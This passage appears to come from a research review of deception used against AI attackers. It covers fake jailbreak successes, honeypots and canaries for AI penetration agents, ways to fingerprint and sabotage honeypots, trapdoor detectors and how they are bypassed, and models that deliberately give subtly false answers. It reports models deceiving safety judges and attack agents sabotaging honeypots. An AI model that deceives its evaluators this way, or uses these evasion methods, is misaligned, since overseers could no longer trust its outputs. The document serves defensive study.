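If g is 71%, then out of 1,000 replies the judge accepts about 49 real ones and 675 false ones, so r, the share of accepted replies that are real, is about 7%. However many requests the program sends, an attacker who can check only K accepted replies has at most a 1 − (1 − r)ᴷ chance of finding a real one. This limit is 7% for one check and 29% for five.

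This limit depends heavily on the attacker's judge and on how many replies the attacker checks. Soosahabi and Namsani also modelled an attacker who combines six judges and accepts a reply only if at least four give it a very high score. This lowers g to 8%, though the judges now miss 18% of the real successes. With five checks, the limit rises to 88%. It falls to 39% if the filter misses only 1% of harmful replies instead of 5%, so misdirection still needs a good filter. The five checks cover only one round of the search. An attacker who checks five replies in each of ten rounds makes 50 checks, which would raise even the original 7% to about 97% if the checks were independent.

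The model also assumes that attackers can't easily verify success. Soosahabi and Namsani note that their method may not work when the attacker can test the result directly, as with a stolen key. The method suits requests for dangerous instructions, which a program can't easily test.

### Tests against attack programs

Soosahabi and Namsani start each misleading reply with a cooperative opening. They then shuffle the words of the request, have a small model expand the result into about 200 words of harmless text, and end with a follow-up question, which makes judges score the reply higher. They tested this on three attack programs with 50 harmful goals each, against two fairly weak target models, one of which had its tendency to refuse removed. The table combines the results for both targets.

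| Attack program | Real successes with blocking | Real successes with misdirection | Runs that ended in a planted false success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| GPTFuzz | 20 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 11 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 31 of 100 |

GPTFuzz stopped after about 7 attempts on average instead of 36. AutoDAN-Turbo, which collects and reuses strategies that seem to work, usually kept going until it ran out of attempts. Soosahabi and Namsani think the false scores had spoiled its choice of strategies.

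They then warned PAIR's judge about misleading replies and made PAIR repeat each apparent success before accepting it. PAIR still ended 35 of 50 runs on a false success, but it achieved two real ones. With blocking, it achieved five real successes, but with so few runs the difference could be chance.

Zhao and colleagues' system, ProAct, uses three models to produce each false answer. When the target model refuses a request, or a separate filter flags one, the first model summarises the topic in a few words. The second writes a false answer from the summary alone, which makes it less likely to give real help by accident. The third acts as the attacker's judge and sends the answer back for revision until it passes. Many of the answers are strings of emoji or hexadecimal digits that supposedly decode to instructions.

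Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct with four attack programs, six target models and four sets of harmful requests. ProAct lowered the attacks' average success rate by between 11 and 61 percentage points, depending on the target. The smallest drop was for GPT-5-mini, which already resisted most attacks. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a conversation, was the hardest program to stop. On one set of requests, ProAct cut its success rate against a small Qwen model from 100% to 52%. ProAct does nothing when the target answers a harmful request and no filter detects it, so it helps a weakly trained model less.

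Adding a filter that checks replies closes much of this gap. When X-Teaming attacked GPT-4.1-mini, its success rate was 8% to 26% with the filter alone and 0% to 2% with the filter and ProAct. A filter that only blocks has to catch every harmful reply in a long attack, whereas one early detection may be enough for a defense that returns false successes, because the attacking program then stops searching.

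### Keeping the attacker talking

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to prolong the attacker's search, rather than end it early, by making the attacker believe that success is close. It divides the work among four language-model agents. One stalls with vague replies, another gives long, technical-sounding but useless answers, a third records the attacker's methods, and the fourth coordinates the others. The replies become more deceptive as the conversation looks more hostile.

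The test used 100 attack conversations of 3 to 10 turns, which began innocently and gradually became harmful. For each model, the table compares HoneyTrap with the best of four other defences.

| Target model | Attacks that succeeded, best other defence | Attacks that succeeded, HoneyTrap | Attackers "misled", HoneyTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 11% | 6% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 12% | 6% | 59% |
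| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 14% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26% | 9% | 67% |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because it records whether judge models found the replies misleading, not how any attacker behaved. All four models are also old by now. The paper's estimates of how much of an attacker's resources HoneyTrap uses up vary widely. With GPT-3.5-turbo, it used up 39% to 62% more than other defences did, but the paper also gives a figure of 19.8 times as much as in "baseline scenarios".

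A long conversation lets the defender study the attacker, but it uses more of the defender's computing time and gives the attacker more chances to get a harmful reply. A false success that ends the search avoids both problems but reveals less about the attacker's methods.

### Training a model to fail harmlessly

All of these systems work around the model, so they do nothing once an attacker has downloaded it. Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Honeypots*, instead train the model to give useless answers when its safeguards fail. They wrote about 5,000 replies that sound harmful but are useless, and paired them with harmful replies to the same requests. Training makes both kinds unlikely but makes the useless reply the likelier of the two. For a request x and a reply y with |y| tokens, the score is

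s(x, y) = (1/|y|) log P(y | x)

where P is the probability that the model gives that reply. An extra term in the training penalises the model unless the useless reply's score exceeds the harmful one's by a set margin.

On Qwen3 8B, this made attacks slightly less successful overall, and human reviewers rated the resulting answers as less usable. However, Simko and colleagues warn that encouraging models to fool judges for its own sake could create new weaknesses or teach a model to misbehave more widely.

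### Misleading someone who copies a model

False answers can also protect a model from theft. An attacker who can query a model but not download it can send it thousands of inputs, record the answers and train a copy on them. Researchers developed the main defences for image classifiers, which return a probability for each possible label.

*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2020) describes a defence that alters the probabilities a classifier returns, to spoil any copy an attacker trains on them. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 90% chance of showing a cat, 8% a dog and 2% a fox. The service might return 55%, 2% and 43% instead. The top label is still right, but the copy learns that cats look a lot like foxes. The defence chooses the change that most misdirects the copy's training, within a limit on how far the probabilities may move. It raised the copy's error rate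 by a factor of up to 85.

Honest users receive the altered probabilities too. Someone who only wants the label may not notice, but a clinic that uses confidence scores to decide which scans to send to a specialist would be relying on false ones. If the defence always preserves the top label, the attacker can ignore the probabilities and train on the labels alone. If it sometimes changes the label, honest users get wrong answers.

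Kariyappa and Qureshi (2020), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, tried to mislead attackers without harming honest users. They observed that attackers rarely have the kind of data the model was built for, so they query it with unusual inputs. The service therefore answers ordinary inputs correctly and gives wrong answers to unusual ones. This reduced the accuracy of the attacker's copy of the model by up to 40% and accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%.

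That average can hide a serious problem for a few people. If 1% of honest queries are unusual and half of those get a wrong answer, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point, but the service is useless to the people who send the unusual queries. A hospital with a new type of scanner might send such queries. An attacker who obtains realistic inputs still gets correct answers. Other defenders plant a weakness, called a trapdoor, so that attacks that exploit it are easy to recognise.

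Soosahabi and Namsani cite recent work that uses deception to stop attackers from copying an agent's harness, with little loss of usefulness. A copy can be partly accurate, so they suggest measuring how faithful it is instead of counting successes and failures.

### Models that choose to lie

Some models give false answers without a separate system to write them. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that leading models may respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but are subtly wrong, even when they have other options.

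According to a summary on the website Paper Notes, *Strategic Dishonesty* tested more than 80 models with a prompt saying that they could not be honest, helpful and harmless all at once. The prompt gave an example of each of three options: a false answer, a refusal and a real answer. Many models chose the false answer, but related models differed sharply. Grok 4 often lied, while Grok 3 rarely did. Because the prompt itself suggested lying, the results show which option a model prefers when given all three, but not how often models lie in ordinary use.

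The researchers also told models to write convincing false answers and gave these to the judges that safety testers use. The answers fooled every judge that relied on the text alone, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones. This is the main objection to false successes as a defence, because the developer's own tests use the same kind of judge as the attacker. A developer's test could count nonsense as real weapon instructions. If the developer then trained the model to refuse, the test score would improve greatly, but the model would be no less dangerous than before.

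#### Detecting the lie inside the model

Developers may be able to detect these false answers by looking inside the model. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A *linear probe* scores them with a weighted sum, as the simplest malware detectors do with a file's features. The researchers trained probes on activations recorded while a model followed instructions to be honest or dishonest about the same facts. According to the summary, the probes flagged more than 99% of the false answers to harmful requests and fewer than 5% of ordinary answers.

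Nobody can safely check whether instructions for a weapon would work, so the researchers also used maths problems, whose answers are easy to check. These came from EvilMath, a set of ordinary problems reworded to involve dangerous subjects, which *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) had introduced. Probes could usually distinguish deliberate errors from correct answers in larger models, but not in small ones. The researchers could raise the share of deliberately wrong answers from about 52% to 96%, or lower it to 5%, by changing the activations along the direction the probe had found. This is good evidence that the probe had found something that affects whether the model lies.

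The evidence from less artificial settings is thinner. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, an earlier study of the method, says its experiments covered only simpler settings. If probes prove reliable, they would give developers an advantage, because someone attacking a model through a commercial service can't see its activations. Outside safety testers usually can't either, but anyone who downloads a model can build a probe for it.

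### Honest users mistaken for attackers

An honest user who gets a refusal knows it and can rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but one who gets a convincing false answer may act on it. A parent who asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed could trigger the same filter as a poisoner, and a wrong answer could be fatal.

Attacks are rare, so many of the people who receive false answers could be honest users. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 0.5% of honest requests. Out of a million requests, it would flag 950 attacks and about 5,000 honest requests. If every flagged request received a false answer, 84% of those answers would go to honest users.

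The published tests provide little evidence about this danger. Zhao and colleagues found that ProAct did not change scores on a standard instruction-following test, but that test consists of ordinary tasks that a model has no reason to refuse. HoneyTrap's 100 harmless conversations cover subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. A fairer test would use questions that sound dangerous but come from nurses, chemists and security staff. Soosahabi and Namsani did not study the effect on honest users, and they accept that people may sometimes need a clear refusal as a warning or an explanation.

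They suggest using misdirection where no person reads the answers, such as between software agents, and having a separate module choose between refusing and misleading based on the estimated likelihood of an attack. A service could also wait for a series of suspicious requests before giving false answers. That would spare someone who asks one suspicious question, but not a malware researcher who asks such questions all day for work.

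Obvious nonsense is safer than a plausible false answer, but a better judge, or an attacker who reads the reply, will recognize it as false sooner. Most people would see that invisible stamps are a joke, and a string of emoji is unlikely to lead anyone into a dangerous mistake. A chemical procedure with one wrong quantity is much riskier for an honest reader, and the model may also get the procedure right by accident. When Soosahabi and Namsani asked a model without safety training to write misleading answers directly, some of the answers were harmful.

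## Do AI attackers avoid traps they recognise?

As AI attackers get better at recognising traps, deception will keep working on them only if they attack traps they recognise. Horizon3 reported in July 2026 that AI models attacked 73% of the traps they recognised. At that rate, even an attacker that recognised 97% of decoys would attack 74% of them. In June, Tracebit had reported that AI attackers did far less damage after only a warning about deception, which seems to conflict with Horizon3's result.

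### What people do

Both companies borrowed their methods from research on people. Some of that research began with three professional red-teamers, who attack clients' systems to test them. *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes how this team attacked a research network several times, about six months apart. At first the team knew nothing about the decoys, which made up 19% of the machines. It aimed 83% of its exploits at decoys and blamed the failures on typing errors and unreliable tools. Before the next attack, the researchers told the team about the decoys. It became more cautious and switched from Windows XP machines to Windows 7 ones, but both groups contained decoys. Later the researchers told the team there were decoys when there were none. The red-teamers spent much of their time hunting for decoys, confidently labelled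 some real machines as decoys, and never worked out that there weren't any.

In the Tularosa study, 139 red-teamers each spent a day attacking their own copy of a network with 50 real machines. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results for 123 of them. Some also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans like real machines but on which every exploit failed. Some read an extra sentence in their instructions: "There may be deception on the network."

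| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 35 people | 28 people |
| 50 decoys | 30 people | 30 people |

Everyone who faced decoys set off an alert before breaking into a real machine. Combining decoys with a warning had the largest effect. 25% of the people who had both tried to use stolen passwords, compared with 53% of those who had neither. *Canaries in the Era of Generative AI* (Cox, 2025) describes a red-teamer who got the warning but faced no decoys, and who blamed a day without a working exploit on "successful deception put into place in the network".

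The warning didn't help people avoid decoys. Among participants who faced decoys, those who were warned attacked twice as many as those who weren't, and misidentified 45% more machines. Few participants ever correctly identified a decoy, so the study provides little evidence about what people do once they recognise one. Participants also had little reason to be careful, because nobody was defending the network and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

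### One snapshot and its trap

A questionnaire can ask about recognition directly. Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues (2024), in *Honeyquest*, showed people short pieces of text that an attacker might see during a break-in, such as a list of files or a web server's reply. Participants could mark any line as something to attack or as a trap to avoid, and number their choices in order. This is one of the paper's examples, with a last column that participants did not see:

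| Line | Text | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HTTP/1.1 200 OK | Harmless |
| 2 | Server: Apache/2.4.1 | Harmless |
| 3 | X-Powered-By: PHP/5.1.6 | A real weakness, because this version of PHP is old and has known flaws |
| 4 | X-Api-Server: /hko/api | A trap, which points to a fake service |

Someone who marks line 3 for attack finds the weakness, but falls for the trap if they also mark line 4. Trying the address on line 4 would set off an alarm in a real break-in, but marking it in the questionnaire has no penalty.

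The 47 participants (35 security professionals and 12 hacking-contest players) gave 3,669 answers to 174 snapshots, 71 of which contained traps. They attacked the trap in 37% of cases and recognised it in 15%. They marked real weaknesses for attack 44% of the time. Adding a trap to a snapshot with a real weakness made them 22% less likely to mark the weakness, though this result covers only five kinds of trap.

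### Models that attack the traps they name

Prinos, Brush and Denton of Horizon3 gave the same 174 snapshots to 21 language models for *Honeyquest for LLMs*, which the company summarises in *Hacking the Hackers*. Each model made three decisions per snapshot, for a total of 10,962. All 21 models attacked traps more often than the average person did.

| Type of snapshot | Traps attacked by models | Traps attacked by people |
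|---|---|---|
| Lists of files | 82% | 42% |
| Web server configuration files | 87% | 54% |
| Web server replies | 84% | 36% |
| Requests to a web application | 70% | 30% |
| All | 78.5% | 37% |

Models were also better at finding real weaknesses, marking 77.6% of them, while people marked 44%. Obvious bait worked especially well on models, which attacked conspicuous passwords and keys 83% to 100% of the time. People recognised the same bait as a trap 46% to 66% of the time.

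Suspecting a trap made little difference to whether a model attacked it. When a model named a trap in its reasoning, it still attacked 73.4% of the time and avoided the trap only 20% of the time. One model called a file named passwords.txt an "obvious honeypot" and still marked it for attack. Models that named traps more often were no better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 named a trap in 98% of its reasoning and attacked 73% of traps, while Llama 4 Maverick named one in 10% and attacked 68%.

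Traps also failed to draw models away from real weaknesses. This may be because a model can mark the lines containing both the trap and the real weakness without penalty. That is a simpler explanation than Horizon3's, which is that an AI attacker works in parallel and takes both. The models in this test weren't working in parallel. The blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered a single fixed prompt in one turn, with no tools or memory.

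The scoring may exaggerate how easily the models are deceived. An answer counts as falling for a trap if any line it marks for attack is a trap, so an attacker who marks more lines will fall for more traps. Someone who marked three out of four lines at random would attack 75% of the traps and find 75% of the real weaknesses, which is close to what the models did. Kahlhofer and colleagues found that people rarely marked every line but marked something for attack in 44% of the harmless snapshots. Horizon3's summary has no equivalent figure for models, so it's unclear whether they are bad at avoiding traps or just mark more lines overall.

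Only the passwords.txt example from Horizon3 clearly shows a model attacking something it had called a trap. In another example, Kimi K2.5 called lines 11 and 12 of a snapshot canaries, then attacked a different trap on line 10, which it took for a real server. In a third, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that a reply from Apache 1.0.3, an ancient web server, was "possibly a honeypot banner, but worth probing". The original Honeyquest lists that line as a real weakness, so attacking it was correct, although Horizon3 presents this as a model falling for a trap.

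Horizon3 concludes that more capable models are no better at resisting traps, but its own figures offer some evidence against this. Claude Opus attacked 92% of traps in version 4.6, 77% in 4.7 and 73% in 4.8, while GPT went from 82% in version 5.4 to 72% in 5.5. The newer models may have attacked fewer traps only because they made fewer marks overall, and even the lowest of these rates is nearly twice the human rate. But the decline fits Tracebit's finding that more capable models are harder to deceive.

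### A warning during a live attack

Tracebit repeated the Tularosa study with AI attackers. The company acknowledged its interest in the result, calling offensive AI agents "an existential threat" to a business like its own. It gave ten models low-level access to a live AWS account and tested them under four conditions to measure the effects of real canaries and of a warning.

Tracebit reports that the share of runs ending in full compromise fell from 20% to 3% when the prompt mentioned that deception might be present. In the company's later tests, full compromise meant that the attacker both gained administrator access and set up a lasting way to get back in. Tracebit scored 599 runs across the four conditions. Even if the comparison used only half of them, about 150 on each side, there would be about 30 full compromises against four or five, a difference far too large to be chance.

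The canaries mostly worked as alarms. *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026), a summary of all 951 runs in the study, reports that in 95.9% of the runs in which the attacker gained administrator access, it had touched a canary before its first critical action. These attackers evidently carried on after setting off an alarm. The median time to the first touch was under two minutes.

Warned models achieved full compromise less often, but they may have touched just as many canaries and failed for other reasons. In the Tularosa study, people who had read the warning attacked more decoys. Planting a way back in is conspicuous, so a model that suspects surveillance might skip that step and still gain administrator access. In its July test of context bombs, Tracebit told models to act stealthily where possible. If the June prompt included the same instruction, the warning may have made models take it more seriously.

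Tracebit points out that defenders can't use this result directly, because the attacker writes the prompt. But defenders can try to create the same doubt through what the attacker finds. OpenAI recommended this at the Black Hat security conference after its own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tracebit's newsletter quotes OpenAI's reasoning that "uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker."

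### Why the results differ

Horizon3's researchers pointed out the conflict themselves and called for more work on it, according to hrbrmstr. Both companies sell deception products, and both results help sell them, although Horizon3 also reported that decoys don't protect real targets by distracting AI attackers.

The prompts explain part of the conflict. Honeyquest participants are all told to look for traps, so every model in Horizon3's test was in effect warned. Without an unwarned group, the test can't show whether a warning changes anything. Unwarned models might have attacked more than 78.5% of the traps. The two studies also measured different outcomes, so a warning could sharply reduce full compromise even if models still attack most of the traps they recognise.

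How much an attacker loses by touching a trap probably explains much of the rest. Under the decision rule for choosing targets, an attacker who thinks a line is 80% likely to be a trap should still attack it if the gain from a real target is more than four times the loss from a trap. In a questionnaire the attacker loses nothing, so attacking makes sense unless it is certain the line is a trap. Opus 4.7's "worth probing" is this reasoning. A live attack uses up time and tokens, and *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) argues that an AI attacker with a limited budget can use signs of deception to decide that a host isn't worth more effort. Tracebit's attackers had less to lose than real ones, though, because an alert didn't end the run and any further penalty existed only in their instructions.

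The *number of steps* seems less important. In 2025, Cox asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to help choose which of several cloud resources to attack. A reminder that one might be a honeypot reversed its choice, even though this was a single question with no tools involved. That's one exchange with one older model, but it shows that a warning can change a model's choice without a long attack. By contrast, NebuSec reported that ARTEX noticed the risk in some of its honeypots during a live attack and went ahead because the reward was real.

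The *decoys* also differed. Many of Honeyquest's traps are obvious, and each sits among a few lines of text. Tracebit hid its canaries among hundreds of resources in an account and designed them to look real. A warned attacker that can't tell which passwords are canaries has to be careful with the real ones too, much as the three red-teamers came to distrust real machines. Full compromise would then become rarer even if the model never recognised a trap.

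The clearest evidence that AI attackers can act on a belief that a target is a trap comes from Tracebit's October test, in which a fake penetration-testing report led some models to leave exploitable targets alone. Those models got their warning from a document they trusted, and a model that only suspects a trap may be more willing to take the risk. Pasquini and colleagues also write that attack agents can recognise honeypots and avoid them. Attackers given a list of honeypot fingerprints have much better grounds for doing so.

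### Separating the explanations

Giving Horizon3's models tools and memory would make the test more realistic, but it would also change the number of steps and the cost of an attack. A better experiment would vary each factor separately with the same models. Researchers could take the questionnaire's snapshots from a live account, so that models judge the same resources in both formats. The main measure would be the share of recognised traps that a model attacks.

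| Possible explanation | The share should fall when |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | The model acts in the live account, even if traps cost nothing |
| Cost | Touching a trap ends the run or loses points, in either format |
| Prompt | The instructions mention deception, in either format |
| Decoys | Realistic canaries replace obvious bait |

It is hard to find out whether a model believes something is a trap without changing its behaviour, because the question itself warns the model. Researchers can avoid this by copying the run just before each action and questioning only the copy. They would also have to count how many real targets each model avoids, because otherwise a model that avoided everything would appear to be the best at recognising traps.

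The experiment does not need to be very large. About 70 recognised traps in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 73% to 50%, if the cases were independent. The unwarned conditions would need the most runs, because models that don't expect deception will recognise fewer traps.

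## Does deception work on an attacker that has studied it?

An attacker that has only been warned about decoys knows that they exist, while one that has studied them also knows what they look like. Many honeypots are open source, so anyone can download one, attack it for as long as they like and publish the details that reveal it as a honeypot. A list of these details is short enough to fit in a prompt.

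### Fingerprints in the prompt

Cordeiro and colleagues, at the Technical University of Denmark, measured how much such a list helps an attacker, using their own attack tool, Rouxii. A language model chooses the probes and interprets the results, while fixed code carries out the probes. The researchers compared two groups of attackers that used the same models, probes and targets and differed only in whether their prompts explained known honeypot fingerprints.

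The targets included three open-source honeypots. Cowrie imitates an SSH server, Conpot imitates an industrial controller, and GasPot imitates a petrol station's tank gauge. The researchers arranged these and a real SSH server into eleven network setups. Three downloadable models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6) attacked each setup twelve times under each prompt. The table shows how often the models correctly identified each honeypot service.

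| Honeypot service | Without fingerprints | With fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Cowrie, SSH | 98 of 144 | 141 of 144 |
| Conpot, web page | 82 of 216 | 215 of 216 |
| Conpot, Modbus (an industrial protocol) | 0 of 216 | 194 of 216 |
| Conpot, S7 (another industrial protocol) | 4 of 216 | 215 of 216 |
| GasPot, tank gauge | 5 of 216 | 214 of 216 |
| All | 189 of 1,008 (19%) | 979 of 1,008 (97%) |

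In each of the twelve repetitions, the uninformed group identified at most 24% of the honeypots and the informed group at least 94%. With the fingerprint list, false alarms on the real SSH server fell from 7 in 142 to 1 in 142, so the informed attackers weren't simply calling everything a honeypot. About half of the study's 1,544 reports come from two older attack programs, PentestGPT and HackingBuddy, which also lacked the list. They identified 11% and 16% of the honeypots they faced, respectively. PentestGPT often got stuck and reached a verdict on only 38% of its honeypots.

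Both Rouxii groups saw nearly the same evidence. The probes found at least one known signal in 1,232 of 1,237 verdicts for the uninformed group and 1,247 of 1,252 for the informed group. For example, Conpot's S7 service describes a system called "Technodrome" or a plant called "Mouser Factory", both names from *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles*. The uninformed models saw these names but almost always missed the reference, while the informed models had a rule that either name means a honeypot.

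Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that "framing, not evidence" limits detection. "Knowledge" might be a better word than "framing", since the prompt amounted to an answer key for the honeypots in the test. The 97% shows that a model can apply a list, but not that it can recognise a decoy missing from the list. The uninformed group's results are a better guide to unfamiliar decoys, but they vary enormously. Those attackers recognised 68% of the SSH honeypots, perhaps because their training data contained more about SSH than about tank gauges. All three models are small by the standards of late 2026, and a leading model may need less help.

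### Attacks on the honeypot itself

An attacker that recognises a honeypot may be able to use it against the defender, because honeypots are programs with flaws of their own. Cordeiro and colleagues looked for flaws that would allow this.

They found that a malformed message could disable Conpot. Its ports still looked open to a simple check and its own log recorded nothing, so a defender could have kept relying on it without knowing it had failed. With GasPot, they could change what the fake gauge reported to later visitors. An attacker could use this to corrupt the data that defenders collect, much as an attacker can mislead a defender who moves decoys to wherever intruders last went. In Cowrie, they found a flaw that froze the intruder's session. They also found a gap in the filter that keeps the honeypot from contacting protected addresses, but they didn't manage to get a connection through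 it.

The informed attackers chose to sabotage the honeypot in 655 of the 663 cases in which they had the option, and the uninformed ones in 140 of 195. These counts are weak evidence of what an AI attacker would do on its own initiative, because the prompt told the models that they needed to test the honeypots' security, and Rouxii supplied the sabotage tools. When the researchers asked the informed attackers for their next step and reminded them that honeypots were present, the attackers proposed exploiting only 21% of the services they had identified as honeypots.

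Defenders can reduce this risk by recording traffic on a separate machine and testing whether a honeypot still answers real requests. After the researchers reported the flaws, Cowrie's maintainers fixed them in the development version. GasPot's weakness is harder to fix because GasPot imitates old equipment that accepts commands from anyone.

### Fingerprints that are hard to remove

Some fingerprints come from the precautions that make a honeypot safe. A defender usually stops a honeypot from contacting other machines so that an intruder can't use it to attack them. An intruder can test for this restriction.

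In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, the AI attacker used two tests to detect honeypots. The first sent unusual messages to a server and compared the replies with those of known honeypots. It caught four of eight honeypots and mistook none of the twelve real machines for honeypots. The second test, run after a break-in, checked whether commands behaved consistently, then told the machine to send data to a collector that the attacker controlled. The researchers tried this test on eight honeypots and eight real machines, and it identified all of them correctly. It also cut the money wasted on each honeypot by 92%.

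The perfect score came partly from the setup, because the researchers had blocked the honeypots from reaching the collector and allowed the real machines to reach it. On a company network, many real servers can't contact arbitrary addresses either, so the test would misclassify them as honeypots. A defender could remove this difference, one of the clearest between decoys and real machines, by putting the same restriction on every server that doesn't need outside access, which is ordinary hardening.

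### A trap inside a classifier

Machine-learning researchers had a similar contest over traps in image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mistake one traffic sign for another by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. To find the change, a program repeatedly adjusts the pixels in whichever direction most raises the wrong label's score.

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) gave that program something easy to find. They trained classifiers to assign a particular label to any picture containing a faint pattern of small squares, which they called a trapdoor. An attacker's search for a way to produce that label tends to end up at the trapdoor, because no other way is easier.

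Pictures altered in this way produce similar activations inside the classifier. If g(x) stands for the activations that picture x produces, the defender averages g over many pictures containing the trapdoor to get a signature, S. The detector then flags any picture for which

cos(g(x), S) > φ

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. φ is a threshold. With a trapdoor for every label and φ set to allow 5% false alarms, the defence caught at least 94% of the pictures produced by each of six standard attacks. The classifiers' accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most about one percentage point.

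None of those six attacks was designed with the trapdoors in mind. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, designed one that was, and in two and a half hours reduced the basic version's detection rate to zero. The attack pushes the picture towards a wrong label whenever the classifier gives the right one, and otherwise makes the picture less like the trapdoor.

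The two tasks tend to undo each other, so the attack removes the part of each push that would make the picture easier to detect. Let a be the direction that most favours a wrong label, and d the direction that most increases the resemblance to the trapdoor. The attack moves along

a − [(a·d)/(d·d)] d

For example, if a is (3, 4) and d is (0, 1), the attack moves along (3, 0), which is a without the part that leads towards the trapdoor.

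This calculation uses the signature S, which a defender would keep secret. Carlini showed that an attacker can estimate S by running an ordinary attack on many pictures, letting the trapdoor catch them, and averaging their activations. The more reliably the trapdoor catches attacks, the better this estimate becomes.

Shan and colleagues responded by computing the signature from a random 5% of the activations, which the defender can change at any time. On handwritten digits, this cut the success rate of an attack that knew the trapdoor from nearly 90% to about 40%. But in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) extended Carlini's method and attacked the published defence, which they describe as including the random selection. Their attack worked on every picture at a 5% false-alarm rate, where the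 original evaluation had reported a 2% success rate for attackers. Shan's team confirmed that the pictures evaded detection.

Carlini had the whole classifier and could try thousands of changes without alerting anyone. An intruder in a company's network can't do that, because each test may alert the defender. But the intruder can download Cowrie, or buy a commercial decoy product, and practise on it beforehand. Deception is probably easiest to defeat when attackers can practise on a copy of it.

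### Decoys that stay secret

Defenders can let attackers study a method as long as one detail stays secret. *Optional Traps* (2026) gives the example of honeywords, decoy passwords that reveal the theft of a password file when someone uses one. Suppose a file holds one real password and 19 decoys for each account. A thief who cracks all 20 and can't tell them apart has a 95% chance of setting off the alarm at the first login, even if the thief knows how honeywords work.

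The decoys have to be convincing. If 19 of the passwords are random characters and the other is a pet's name followed by a year, the thief will know which to try. A language model that has already read the victim's files might be good at picking out the real password, so decoys that fooled human thieves may need improvement.

A canary password in a configuration file has the same advantage. It runs no software that an attacker could probe, so the attacker can judge it only by its name, its location and the text around it. Using the password is the surest way to test it, but that sets off the alarm.

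### Changing and copying

Honeypots have more features that can give them away, but defenders can vary those features. Bridges and colleagues cite experiments on the Cowrie honeypot in which changing its welcome messages, files and network services made it significantly harder to detect. By the earlier formula, if such changes lowered an informed attacker's detection rate from 97% to 50%, the number of decoys needed to deter the attacker would fall from about 33 per real host to about two. The 50% is only an illustration, because nobody has repeated the Rouxii experiment with customised honeypots.

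Many owners never make these changes. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study that found 7,605 honeypots on the internet, 27% of which had not been updated for at least 31 months, so releasing a patch does not help them. Bridges and colleagues also expect an intelligent attacker to see through honeypots run by language models, because a model can improve the replies but can't fix every inconsistency in the simulated machine.

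Defenders can instead build the decoy from the real application. An isolated copy of a company's own web service runs the same code as the original, so it has the same quirks and none of the fingerprints of honeypot software. An intruder could still recognize the copy by its blocked connections, invented customer records or lack of other users. The copy also costs more to maintain and contains the real application's flaws, which an intruder could study before attacking the original.

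### Studying the attacker in return

Defenders can also study the attacker and choose traps that work on the model it uses. The decoys in *Say Shibboleth* identify the model by asking for a name or a piece of writing.

Pasquini and colleagues could usually identify an AI attacker's model just from the model names it gave. Attackers often tried several names, and 13 of the 15 models tested gave the name of a retired version of Claude at some point. The researchers therefore listed common false names and took the first plausible name that wasn't on the list. This identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% when they took the first name given.

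An attacker who has read the paper can tell the model to lie about its name. When the researchers told six models to give a particular false name, the share of runs with the right declared name fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of identification from writing style fell only from 81% to 77%. That test was fairly easy, with a single task and writing samples from every model and harness involved. In the main experiment, with 15 models and seven kinds of task, identification from writing style alone was right 54% of the time on the same decoy, which is still far better than guessing.

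The researchers then changed the rule to ignore any declared name for which they had no writing samples, which brought accuracy back to 79%. But this worked because all the false names belonged to models outside the sample collection. An attacker who knew the new rule could give the name of a model in the collection, and the defender would believe it. The defender would do better to ignore all declared names and rely on the writing. The attacker could then have a second model rewrite the text, which the researchers didn't test.

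Pasquini and colleagues call deception a "depreciating asset" because each use makes a technique more widely known. They therefore produce new traps automatically. A language model designs a trap, several AI attackers try it, and another model checks whether their behaviour differs enough to tell the attackers apart. The system then prompts each attacker to report whether it judged the target to be a honeypot and why, and uses the answers to revise the trap. This should make it easier to replace traps that attackers have learned to recognise. Attackers could use the same process to find fingerprints, and the researchers have published their code, so the defender keeps an advantage only if its current traps stay private.

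### Training against prompt injection

Traps that rely on planted instructions will lose their effect even if no attacker studies them, because developers train models to ignore such instructions. This training is mainly meant to protect ordinary users, but it also protects an AI attacker that runs on the same model.

Pasquini and colleagues tested this protection on five models: Claude Opus 5, two GLM models and two DeepSeek models. One fake server carried a prompt injection that asked the model to report its name. Another required the name to connect. Requiring the name obtained the true one in 14 of 15 runs, while the prompt injection obtained it in none of 30. In the 21 injection runs where the attackers had not already seen a giveaway in the server's name, they always recognised the text as a prompt injection, and in 12 of those runs they went on to call the server a honeypot or trap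 because of it.

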